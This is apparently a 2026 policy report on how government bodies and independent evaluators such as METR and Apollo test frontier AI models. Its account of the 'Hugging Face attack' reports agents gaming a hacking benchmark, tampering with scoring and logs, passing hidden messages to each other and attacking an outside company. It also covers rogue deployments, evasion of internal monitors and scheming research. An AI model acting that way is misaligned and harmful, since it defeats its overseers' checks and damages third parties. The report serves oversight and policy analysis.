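By October 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 models in about two years, or roughly 15 a year. DSIT gave the same figure of "more than 30" in July 2026, so the total doesn't show how much the pace has changed since. Between January and October 2026, the institute published four blog posts, each reporting tests of a single new model: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. It certainly tested others, and it shares some results only with government agencies and companies.

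OpenAI alone released GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol by the summer, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If a developer releases a new version every two or three months, a test that takes five months to build has to be ready for a model that does not exist when the work starts. Zero Energy, which its designers had expected to last through 2026, shows this risk.

Each model also takes more work to test than before. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step. He said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

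AI can read some of the transcripts, and UK AISI has used frontier models to look for security mistakes in its own research platform. People still have to check the important cases because the AI can be wrong. One of the institute's statistical methods estimates how reliably a language model grades other models' answers.

Ministers have also given the institute more to do. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that UK AISI will help the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department find ways to contain AI agents that get out of control. The institute has useful experience of this from its own incident in July. But responding to emergencies requires people at short notice, often the same specialists it needs for pre-release tests.

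Developers have their own safety staff, whose work leaves less for the government to find out itself. They also have far more money than the oversight bodies. The New York Times reported that Anthropic might soon be worth $900 billion. As part of the British biosecurity plan, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than three times UK AISI's planned annual budget. Credits cost a company less than their face value, but the offer still indicates the difference in scale.

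### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is harder to compare because much of its work is legal. It has to assess companies' reports and replies, handle complaints, and supervise products as well as models. A case against one large developer could occupy lawyers and technical specialists for months.

The EU AI Office's own ability to test models is less developed. The Commission was still building its secure test environments in September 2026, by which time UK AISI had been running tests for more than two years. The office can read a company's documents without these environments, but it needs them or a capable contractor to check a claim about what a model can do.

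The Commission can avoid the slow process of hiring permanent officials by appointing outside experts for an evaluation. But UK AISI, the US centre and the developers also want the best candidates, and the Commission has to check candidates' ties to AI companies. The stricter it is about those ties, the fewer experts it can choose from. It also needs enough specialists on its own staff to judge a contractor's work, because the provider will challenge any weak point if the evaluation leads to a penalty.

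A regulator probably does not need to test every model. The Office can use companies' reports to choose which ones to examine closely, much as a tax authority audits only some returns. This works if companies believe that an evaluation is possible and would find their mistakes. They have little reason to be sure of that until the Office has completed one.

### What sharing the work can save

Suppose that *k* institutes each build a test at cost *F* and run it on *n* models at cost *m* per model. The total cost is:

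*k*(*F* + *nm*)

If the institutes share the test but each still runs it on every model, the total work falls to *F* + *knm*. If they also divide the models between them, it falls to *F* + *nm*. A hypothetical example has five institutes, six models, and a test that takes 20 person-months to build and one person-month to run on each model.

| Arrangement | Months of work |
|---|---|
| Every institute builds and runs its own test | 130 |
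| They share the test, and each runs it on every model | 50 |
| They share the test and divide the models | 26 |

Sharing the test itself brings most of the saving, and it is politically easier than dividing the models among institutes, which requires each government to trust another's results and developers to give several institutes access. Some repetition is still worth funding, because a second team may notice a mistake in the set-up like the one that gave the Astra models a better start on Zero Energy.

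The formula doesn't account for the risk that a secret test will leak to a developer, which grows as the test is shared with more people. Institutes can safely publish general software such as Inspect, but they have to be more careful with the questions and the simulated networks.

### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the main forum for this cooperation. It began in 2024 with nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. It took its present name in 2025, and UK AISI coordinates it, according to a minister's March 2026 answer to Parliament, published on Parallel Parliament. The new name leaves out "safety", as do the names of its British and American members.

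In July 2025 the network published a joint exercise to improve methods for testing AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Such an exercise can show whether two teams get the same result from the same model. If they don't, the difference may come from the instructions, the tools or how they marked the answers. A government that saw only one result might mistake such a difference for a change in the model.

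The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice and open questions in measuring AI, according to AISI. Agreed methods save a new institute work, but they do not give it a frontier model to test. The network's published work has been more about methods than about dividing the year's model releases among members.

### Agreements between two governments

The AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States published joint tests of unreleased models in 2024, and their partnership agreement also provides for exchanges of expert staff.

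The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was different because the Chinese model was already available to the public. It shows that the two bodies can still produce joint results within a week of a release, using a range that UK AISI had already built. But having two institutes involved did not overcome the limits caused by how the developer hosted the model.

The White House's request to keep unreleased American models from UK AISI showed that cooperation on them depends on Washington. While such a request is in force, the smaller American centre and its partner agencies have to do the early testing without the larger British team. After the request was reversed in October, the AI minister named Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models UK AISI was testing, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

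The year before Britain's agreement with the new Australian institute, Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, visited Australia and met government leaders. A new institute therefore takes up British staff time at first and helps Britain only later, if it develops skills or tests that Britain lacks. An institute that specialised in one subject might help sooner than one that copied the whole British programme.

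In June 2026 Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on ensuring that companies develop advanced AI safely and on understanding its risks. The statement gives UK AISI a link with the EU's largest member state, but the Commission, not Germany, enforces the rules on frontier models. The minister also told Parliament about an agreement with Singapore and said that UK AISI works especially closely with Britain's security partners on national security. That cooperation may matter more than the public agreements, but outsiders can't judge how much work it saves.

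### Conflicts of interest

Several of UK AISI's leaders used to work for the companies whose models it tests. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI. AISI says that its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University.

Testers' future jobs are as much of a worry as their past ones. A tester on £145,000 may hope for a job that pays ten times as much at a company whose model they are testing. They could help that company without falsifying anything, by spending less time on an awkward result, accepting the company's explanation too readily or choosing research topics that it likes. People who have worked in the industry may also share its assumptions about which risks are acceptable, even if they never go back.

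Owning shares is a more direct conflict of interest, and easier to remove. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government. The New York Times put the company's value at about $4 billion in early 2023 and said it might soon reach $900 billion. On those figures, a stake worth $10,000 in early 2023 could have grown to as much as $2.25 million, before dilution from new shares. Selling was therefore a real sacrifice, and Hogarth no longer gains if Anthropic's value rises.

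Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, recently took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. In her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how ARIA would protect commercially valuable information, and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by stepping back from particular decisions. The second question also applies to small testing bodies, because if only two or three people can run a test, one of them can't easily withdraw from every case that involves a former employer.

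The case for hiring from developers is strongest for work that depends on knowing how a company trains its models. People who have trained frontier models know where the weaknesses are likely to be and can tell when a company's explanation does not make sense. Without them, a government would have to rely even more on what the companies say. Defenders of this hiring usually argue that nobody else has the skills, but that is too strong as a general rule, since UK AISI also recruits successfully from universities and the intelligence agencies.

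The institute's record gives some reassurance. It published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks while OpenAI was selling the model, and The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Finding serious flaws can also help a researcher's career, because developers want to hire people who are good at it. Tests that nobody ran and results that stayed private are harder to detect.

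A government can also be too suspicious of industry experience, which may be why the US centre lost Collin Burns so quickly. Excluding people for having worked at a particular company shrinks an already small pool of candidates, and it can replace a commercial bias with a political one.

A body can prevent some conflicts of interest by requiring staff to sell their shares, keeping them away from tests of a recent employer's models and making them wait before joining a company whose models they have tested. Each rule makes recruitment harder, and a long wait is especially likely to deter people who would already have to accept lower pay. The EU checks outside experts' past contracts, but this can't reveal a job offer that comes a year later.

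Money from developers raises similar questions about the whole institution. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million that UK AISI's Alignment Project had raised by February 2026. The grants pay for outside research, so OpenAI is not directly paying UK AISI to test its models. UK AISI could still defend its independence more easily if public funds covered its entire testing budget and it published what each developer gives it, including free use of models.

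## How do the government bodies work with METR and other independent evaluators?

Governments and independent evaluators share money, methods and sometimes models. UK AISI helps fund METR, the best-known evaluator, and the EU AI Office pays METR for technical advice. But in autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let private evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators see more of how the companies train and monitor their models than UK AISI or the US centre is known to see.

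### The main evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are likely to lose control of their AI agents. It grew out of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. METR's *Updates* lists pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. METR staff have also tried to get past the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor agents inside the companies. They spent three weeks at each company and found new weaknesses at both.

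In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million. That is about seven times the US centre's annual budget, although donors may pay it over several years. METR gets most of its money from foundations and individuals. It takes no money from frontier AI companies or donations from their employees, but it uses large amounts of free tokens from the companies.

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's broadest study so far, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used the models. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Meta's participation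 is notable because neither the British nor the American government has announced a testing agreement with Meta.

Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. *Scheming research* reports that Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. Apollo also offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. Redwood Research is a smaller nonprofit that looks for ways to use AI safely even if the model is trying to subvert its users. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a commercial security company that focuses on hacking.

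### Links with governments

The EU AI Office has a contract with METR for help with methods of assessing loss of control, which provides a small part of METR's income. UK AISI donates to METR and works with it as a partner. In the United States, METR belongs to a consortium that NIST set up around the original AI Safety Institute, and it commented on two NIST drafts in 2024. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate in September 2026.

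Public and private testers also share methods. UK AISI measures hacking ability with time horizons, a measure METR introduced for software work, and it worked with Irregular to study the effect of computing budgets. Public and private testers sometimes test the same model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with both government institutes and with METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs, and that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model.

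These ties could become awkward for the EU AI Office. If it investigated Anthropic, one of its technical advisers would be METR, whose staff work in Anthropic's offices. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but relies on it for access and free tokens, so the Commission would have to decide whether METR was independent enough to help with an evaluation.

METR's duty of confidentiality also limits what it can tell governments. It restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models only by code names (METR, 2026). METR can still teach the AI Office how to test for loss of control, but it probably can't share what it has seen inside a company.

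### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, is the most detailed independent account of a serious AI incident. No government body has published a comparable study of the attack it covers.

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tests that launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to use a particular software flaw to break into a target and retrieve a flag, as in UK AISI's capture-the-flag challenges. Some tasks were impossible because of faults in the benchmark.

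OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store. An agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages there by creating folders, and other agents soon found the messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without completing the tasks. But they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way, so they looked for ways to replace the targets, change the logs or tamper with the scoring. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up this check, so the flags the agents already had would have been enough.

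About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

### How independent was the investigation?

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They started on 29 July, the day they reached an agreement with the company. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, an amount equal to 4% of the US centre's annual budget.

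The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. It excluded three others that a regulator would want answered: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how badly the agents had compromised security, and whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. METR also did not study whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. California later sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

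The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. To check that the set was reasonably complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. But they could not run the main model involved, and they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes in its analysis, and the investigators took some time to notice them.

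OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version included more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

METR also disclosed that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. The disclosure is to METR's credit, but it shows a weakness in voluntary investigations, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient even if the company doesn't pay it.

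In a letter reproduced by Capitol Releases (2026), a member of Congress later asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information. METR had already proposed stronger terms than those in OpenAI's invitation. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

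### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors the model, which an outside tester cannot judge by testing the model alone. Apollo's criticism also applies to government testing, since the voluntary agreements mostly cover access to models, not to companies' procedures.

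Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer and have continuing access, are meant to fill this gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to bring them in, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can criticise these redactions in public without revealing what the company removed.

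Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic plans to give evaluators three levels of access, and those at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at that level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report.

The consulting company Accenture is also due to evaluate Anthropic's models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for this work but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says that an evaluator should be independent of the company it evaluates and hold no shares in it. The contract may be too small to make a firm of Accenture's size dependent on Anthropic, but the same payment could matter a great deal to a small nonprofit.

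### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will look for scheming, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training.

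*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms of Apollo's evaluation of OpenAI. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

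Testing specific claims makes it easier to see whether a company was right. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) favours this approach and draws on auditing in other industries. However, an evaluator working through a list of claims may miss a danger that isn't on it.

Mowshowitz seems right that OpenAI chose credible partners but did not keep Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen these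 relationships over time.

Private conversations with employees are especially valuable because employees may know of a problem that the evaluators would not think to look for. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account. Whichever account is right, evaluators learn less from employees who are afraid to talk, and the EU's anonymous whistleblower tool may be a safer route for those employees.

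Goodfire's role is the hardest to call independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

### Who chooses, who pays and who sees the result?

Laws and public agreements are also increasing demand for outside checks. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The Code makes exceptions if the model is at least as safe as another that already meets its conditions, or if the provider searched early enough and still could not find a qualified evaluator. Because few experienced evaluators are available, providers could use the second exception often.

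The companies that signed the voluntary White House accord also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Some auditors might check only that a company followed its own procedures, while others might test whether those procedures keep a model under control.

| Outside check | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | The provider | The Code sets no funding arrangement | The AI Office, through the provider's model report |
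| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic and the public, after redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; publication rights more limited than METR's |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI and the public, after redactions |
| White House accord | The company | The company | Not stated |
| Testing by UK AISI or the US centre | The government body does the work | Taxpayers | The government and usually the developer; sometimes the public |

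In every private arrangement in the table, the developer chooses its own evaluator. An audit law such as Illinois's can require an outside check, and a register of auditors such as California's can help keep out unqualified firms. But if a developer can still pick and pay any firm on the register, it can favour one with a reputation for being easy to work with. A public body could prevent this by assigning the auditor, or by collecting fees from all developers and paying the auditor itself.

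Publication has also caused conflict. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open during the talks. Even when a review is published, readers may be unable to check the evidence behind it. METR (2026) noted in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research that the report relied heavily on internal tests and a private staff survey. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence out of the report.

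### What does government testing add?

Some government testing now overlaps with private work. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, which also concern governments. Private evaluators can move faster. METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack four weeks after reaching an agreement with OpenAI. The EU AI Office sent its detailed questions about the summer's incidents more than two months after that.

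The AI Office can ask about the subjects that OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded, such as whether the company's safeguards were adequate. It can fine a company that refuses to answer, whereas an evaluator can only report the refusal or withdraw. METR's findings could still help the Office decide which documents and transcripts to demand.

The advantage of UK AISI and the US centre is less clear, because they also depend on developers' consent. A company may lose more goodwill by shutting out a government than by ending a contract with a nonprofit, but Anthropic still released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. Government testers also face political pressure, as the White House's request to withhold models from Britain showed. METR's team at Anthropic is currently better placed than either body to gather evidence about training or a company's internal monitoring.

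Governments are most useful for tests that require classified knowledge, for instance about weapons, which private evaluators cannot easily get. Senator Maria Cantwell similarly argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* that federal agencies should lead testing and draw on the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security.

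The government's advantage over private evaluators is less clear-cut in testing for hacking risks. CAISI's experts at first thought the flaws they had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker. OpenAI says they then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced a working attack. That took skill in two fields, but a good private team could have done it. The government's main advantage comes after the flaws are found, when it can warn hospitals, banks and other possible targets without publishing the details.

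Protecting sensitive information is a challenge for both government and independent testers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Still, an organisation that works inside several rival companies is an attractive target, and intelligence agencies have far more experience of defending such information. But government testers also make mistakes, as UK AISI's incident in July showed.

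The best argument for keeping both government and independent evaluators is that they have different weaknesses. A developer can choose a friendly independent evaluator, but it has no such choice with UK AISI. A government can suppress its own tester's report, but would find it harder to suppress one that METR has the right to publish. This protection depends on how separate the two are. METR gets money from UK AISI and the AI Office and free computing from developers, so it would be safer if no single funder or company could stop its work by withdrawing support.

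## Which further steps could be taken within months?

Governments could take several useful steps in the first half of 2027 without passing a law. The fastest would be to publish documents they already hold, such as the American testing framework and the terms on which UK AISI gets access to models. A first European evaluation would take longer but could lead to an enforceable order. Britain and the United States would each need to pass a statute to create a general power to stop a model's release.

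### A first European evaluation

The Commission has the authority to evaluate models but has not yet done so. The easiest way to start would be with a model already on sale in Europe and a narrow question, such as whether skilled testers can get past its safeguards against hacking. Choosing a released model would avoid the argument over whether the AI Act covers models still in testing.

The testing could be quick, since UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model came out. But the Commission would also have to consult the member states' board, check its experts for conflicts of interest and arrange access with the provider, so an evaluation would more realistically take two to four months. Mondaq expects evaluations to follow the first requests for information.

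Paying six specialists UK AISI's top salary for three months would cost about £218,000, plus the legal work. Tokens would add little to the cost, since a dozen attempts at the Zero Energy range cost about $2,000.

An evaluation would probably find a weakness, since UK AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested for its Trends Report. Showing that a weakness breaks the law would be harder, because Article 55 does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

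The main risk is a poor first evaluation. The provider would challenge the method in court, and a defeat would weaken later cases. The Office could reduce that risk by having a second team repeat the test before relying on the result. It also doesn't have to seek a penalty the first time. Even an evaluation that found no breach would show developers that the Office can check their answers.

### Measures and commitments

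If an evaluation ended in late March, the provider would have ten working days to respond, so an order could not come before the second half of April.

A binding commitment from OpenAI or Anthropic could be faster. If either company volunteered to change how it tests agents, it would not first have to settle with the AI Office whether the AI Act covers such tests.

The American guidance of 16 October could supply much of the wording. According to The Vanguard USA, it advises developers to let agents connect only to approved addresses, through a gateway that people monitor. It also suggests placing decoys, called "canaries", that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not. Before restarting agents after an incident, a developer should check that its monitoring and shutdown systems work.

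A company might offer only what it already does. A binding commitment would still be useful, because a company can drop its own policy at any time but risks a fine if it breaks the commitment. A commitment about testing practices would also outlast any one model. The Office's continuing cost would be the technical staff or outside auditors needed to check compliance.

### Guidance on models in internal testing

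The Commission could publish guidance on how the Act applies before a model is released, as it has already done on which models count as general-purpose. A few lawyers and technical staff could probably draft it in three to six months. The guidance would need to explain whether a company with one model on the market must assess the risks of testing its next model, and when an escaped agent causes the Act to apply.

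The question matters because companies may never release their most capable models. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien collected the views of researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. O'Brien noted that companies first use their strongest models internally, and might keep some of them internal to speed up their own research. He wanted the American benchmark to cover these models whether or not a company plans to release them. If the EU's AI Act applies only from release, it also leaves out models that companies use only internally.

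Guidance cannot widen the law, and a court could reject the Commission's reading. But companies would know the Commission's position before running a risky test. If the narrow reading turned out to be right, EU lawmakers would know they had to amend the Act.

### British best practice

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, describes the problems the institute expects frontier developers to face and the practices it considers most urgent. The institute plans to develop these practices with industry and others. It needs no new power for this, because sharing its research is already part of its job.

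The institute has relevant experience. Its staff have attacked the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own agents, and in July 2026 they published early lessons from that work. It has also written principles for evaluating safeguards and a protocol for elicitation experiments. The American agencies published their ten practices about three months after the Hugging Face attack, so publishing a first British set by spring 2027 seems feasible. The work would mainly take up the time of senior researchers who are also needed to test new models.

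It's less clear that developers would follow the advice. Many organisations adopted the institute's Inspect software, but it saves them work, and stricter controls on agents would add to it. The strongest reason to think developers might comply is that voluntary practices can acquire legal weight. The AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with up-to-date methods, and the Commission could treat a well-supported British practice as evidence of what is up to date.

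### Minimum testing times

UK AISI and the US centre could each ask developers to guarantee a minimum period for testing. They could add this guarantee to their existing agreements within a few months, if the developers consented.

The Zero Energy results give some idea of how long the period should be. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so 12 runs of that length would take:

12 × 42.6 hours ≈ 511 hours, or about 21 days one at a time and 5 days four at a time

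If staff then needed a week to read the transcripts and another to retest the developer's fixes, the whole job would take a little under three weeks. That is close to the 21 days in a Senate bill from July 2026 and well within the 30-day maximum in Executive Order 14409. The estimate covers only hacking tests and assumes that the range already exists.

Theo Bearman, another researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, wrote that outside evaluators had struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. He wanted agencies to be able to use the full 30 days, with clear expectations about how a company must act on the findings before passing the model on.

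Outside testing can run alongside a company's own final checks, so it need not delay a release by the full three weeks, which competing developers would object to. The risk is that the company changes the model after the tests. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished a range that the earlier one had failed, which is a good reason to require notice of major changes and a short retest.

### Published terms of access

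Britain has published its memorandum with Google DeepMind. It could publish the equivalent terms for other developers within a month or two, at almost no cost. The most useful details would be how many days testers have, whether they get versions without safeguards, how much of a model's reasoning they can read, and who decides on publication.

This would help because most of UK AISI's agreements are private, so nobody outside government and the companies can compare their terms with what the companies have promised. The terms of OpenAI's deal with Apollo were public, so Mowshowitz could compare them with what Altman had promised.

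A company might offer less if it knew that rivals and the press would read the terms. The government could respond by publishing standard minimum terms and keeping sensitive technical details private. DeepMind's decision to sign a public memorandum suggests that publicity does not deter every developer.

If the terms were published, outsiders could tell when a company had not kept to them, but Britain would still not be protected from another American request to withhold models. According to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, ministers spent weeks negotiating to keep access, including at a meeting of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the UN General Assembly. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said afterwards that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed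 about the permanence of any outcome".

### Opening up the American scheme

Within weeks, the White House and the three lead agencies could publish the framework for testing covered frontier models. They wrote it, so they don't need permission from Congress. They could keep the benchmark secret and release the rest.

Five Democratic senators have already called for this. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, announced their letter the day after the White House said the framework was final. The senators criticised the standards for judging a model's national security risk as opaque. The administration could defend flexible rules as a way to respond to unexpected models, but it could keep that flexibility by publishing a normal procedure and explaining each departure from it to Congress.

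CAISI could also resume publishing regular reports, at little extra cost, if the Commerce Department and the White House allowed it. It published two assessments of Chinese models within a week in July, so the first new report could appear within a month or two. A fixed schedule, such as one report a quarter, would make it harder for officials to delay an awkward result without anyone noticing.

Reports on American models would be the most valuable, but also the most contentious because the companies' rivals and potential attackers would read them. The British reports on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos Preview show that a tester can publish scores and general findings without giving the details of attacks.

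### A larger American budget

Congress controls the centre's funding. A draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times its present funding. The draft would also have established the centre in law, so a Commerce secretary could not simply abolish it.

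An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money separately. The draft's sponsors later split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the House Science Committee had approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. An increase to $100 million within months is therefore unlikely.

The centre could not spend a large budget increase well within months, because it has no permanent director and, as O'Brien warned, government hiring and security clearance move "at the speed of bureaucracy". His institute suggests a reserve of experts who already have clearance and can join in an emergency. A smaller increase would be easier to use. Ten more specialists at about $195,000 each would cost roughly $2 million a year, a fifth of the present budget.

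UK AISI's record suggests that money helps, since it has more funding than the US centre and developers credit it with more findings in their recent safety documents. But UK AISI also had steadier leadership and more influence in its own government, so funding may not explain the whole difference.

### Outside assessors and trusted partners

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes two changes to the scheme under Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the director of the NSA can both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

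Under the first change, the Defense Department would appoint some federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres are independent organisations that do long-term technical work for the government. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services after an outside security check.

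These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Defense Department contracts, so the department could probably appoint the first of them within three to six months. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would add time and expense, but considers both manageable. To avoid using up the 30-day window, an assessor could review the benchmark in advance and then check only disputed or borderline decisions.

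Liu also argues that the centres would have no stake in the result because they don't depend on developers for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could still catch technical errors, but they would be less convincing as a check on political pressure. Bearman instead proposes setting standards under which other qualified evaluators could get access to models. That would widen the choice of evaluators, though few of them have the necessary clearances.

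The second change is to publish criteria for which trusted partners may receive a model before the public does. Liu wants NIST to write these criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA, and to base them on an organisation's function. A hospital network or a power company could then see whether it qualified. NIST routinely writes standards and could publish a draft within a few months. Attackers might use the criteria to identify organisations with early access, but NIST could describe the types of organisation without naming those chosen. The same criteria could be used to decide whether UK AISI qualifies.

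### A shared channel for incidents

OpenAI's tests went wrong in early July 2026 and UK AISI's later the same month. A shared channel would let one tester warn the others before they repeated its mistake. The American guidance, which calls for voluntary reports to both CAISSI and the NSA, is a starting point.

It also provides definitions, which The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. In a "control incident", one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator set. A "near-miss" is an event that carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but does not become one. For example, a tester might find that a supposedly isolated agent could reach the internet and fix the fault before the agent used it.

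The definition excludes agents that an outsider hijacked with malicious instructions. That makes sense for studying a model's behaviour, but an organisation under attack can't tell why an agent is attacking it. Organisations should therefore be able to report an incident on a shared form before investigators classify it.

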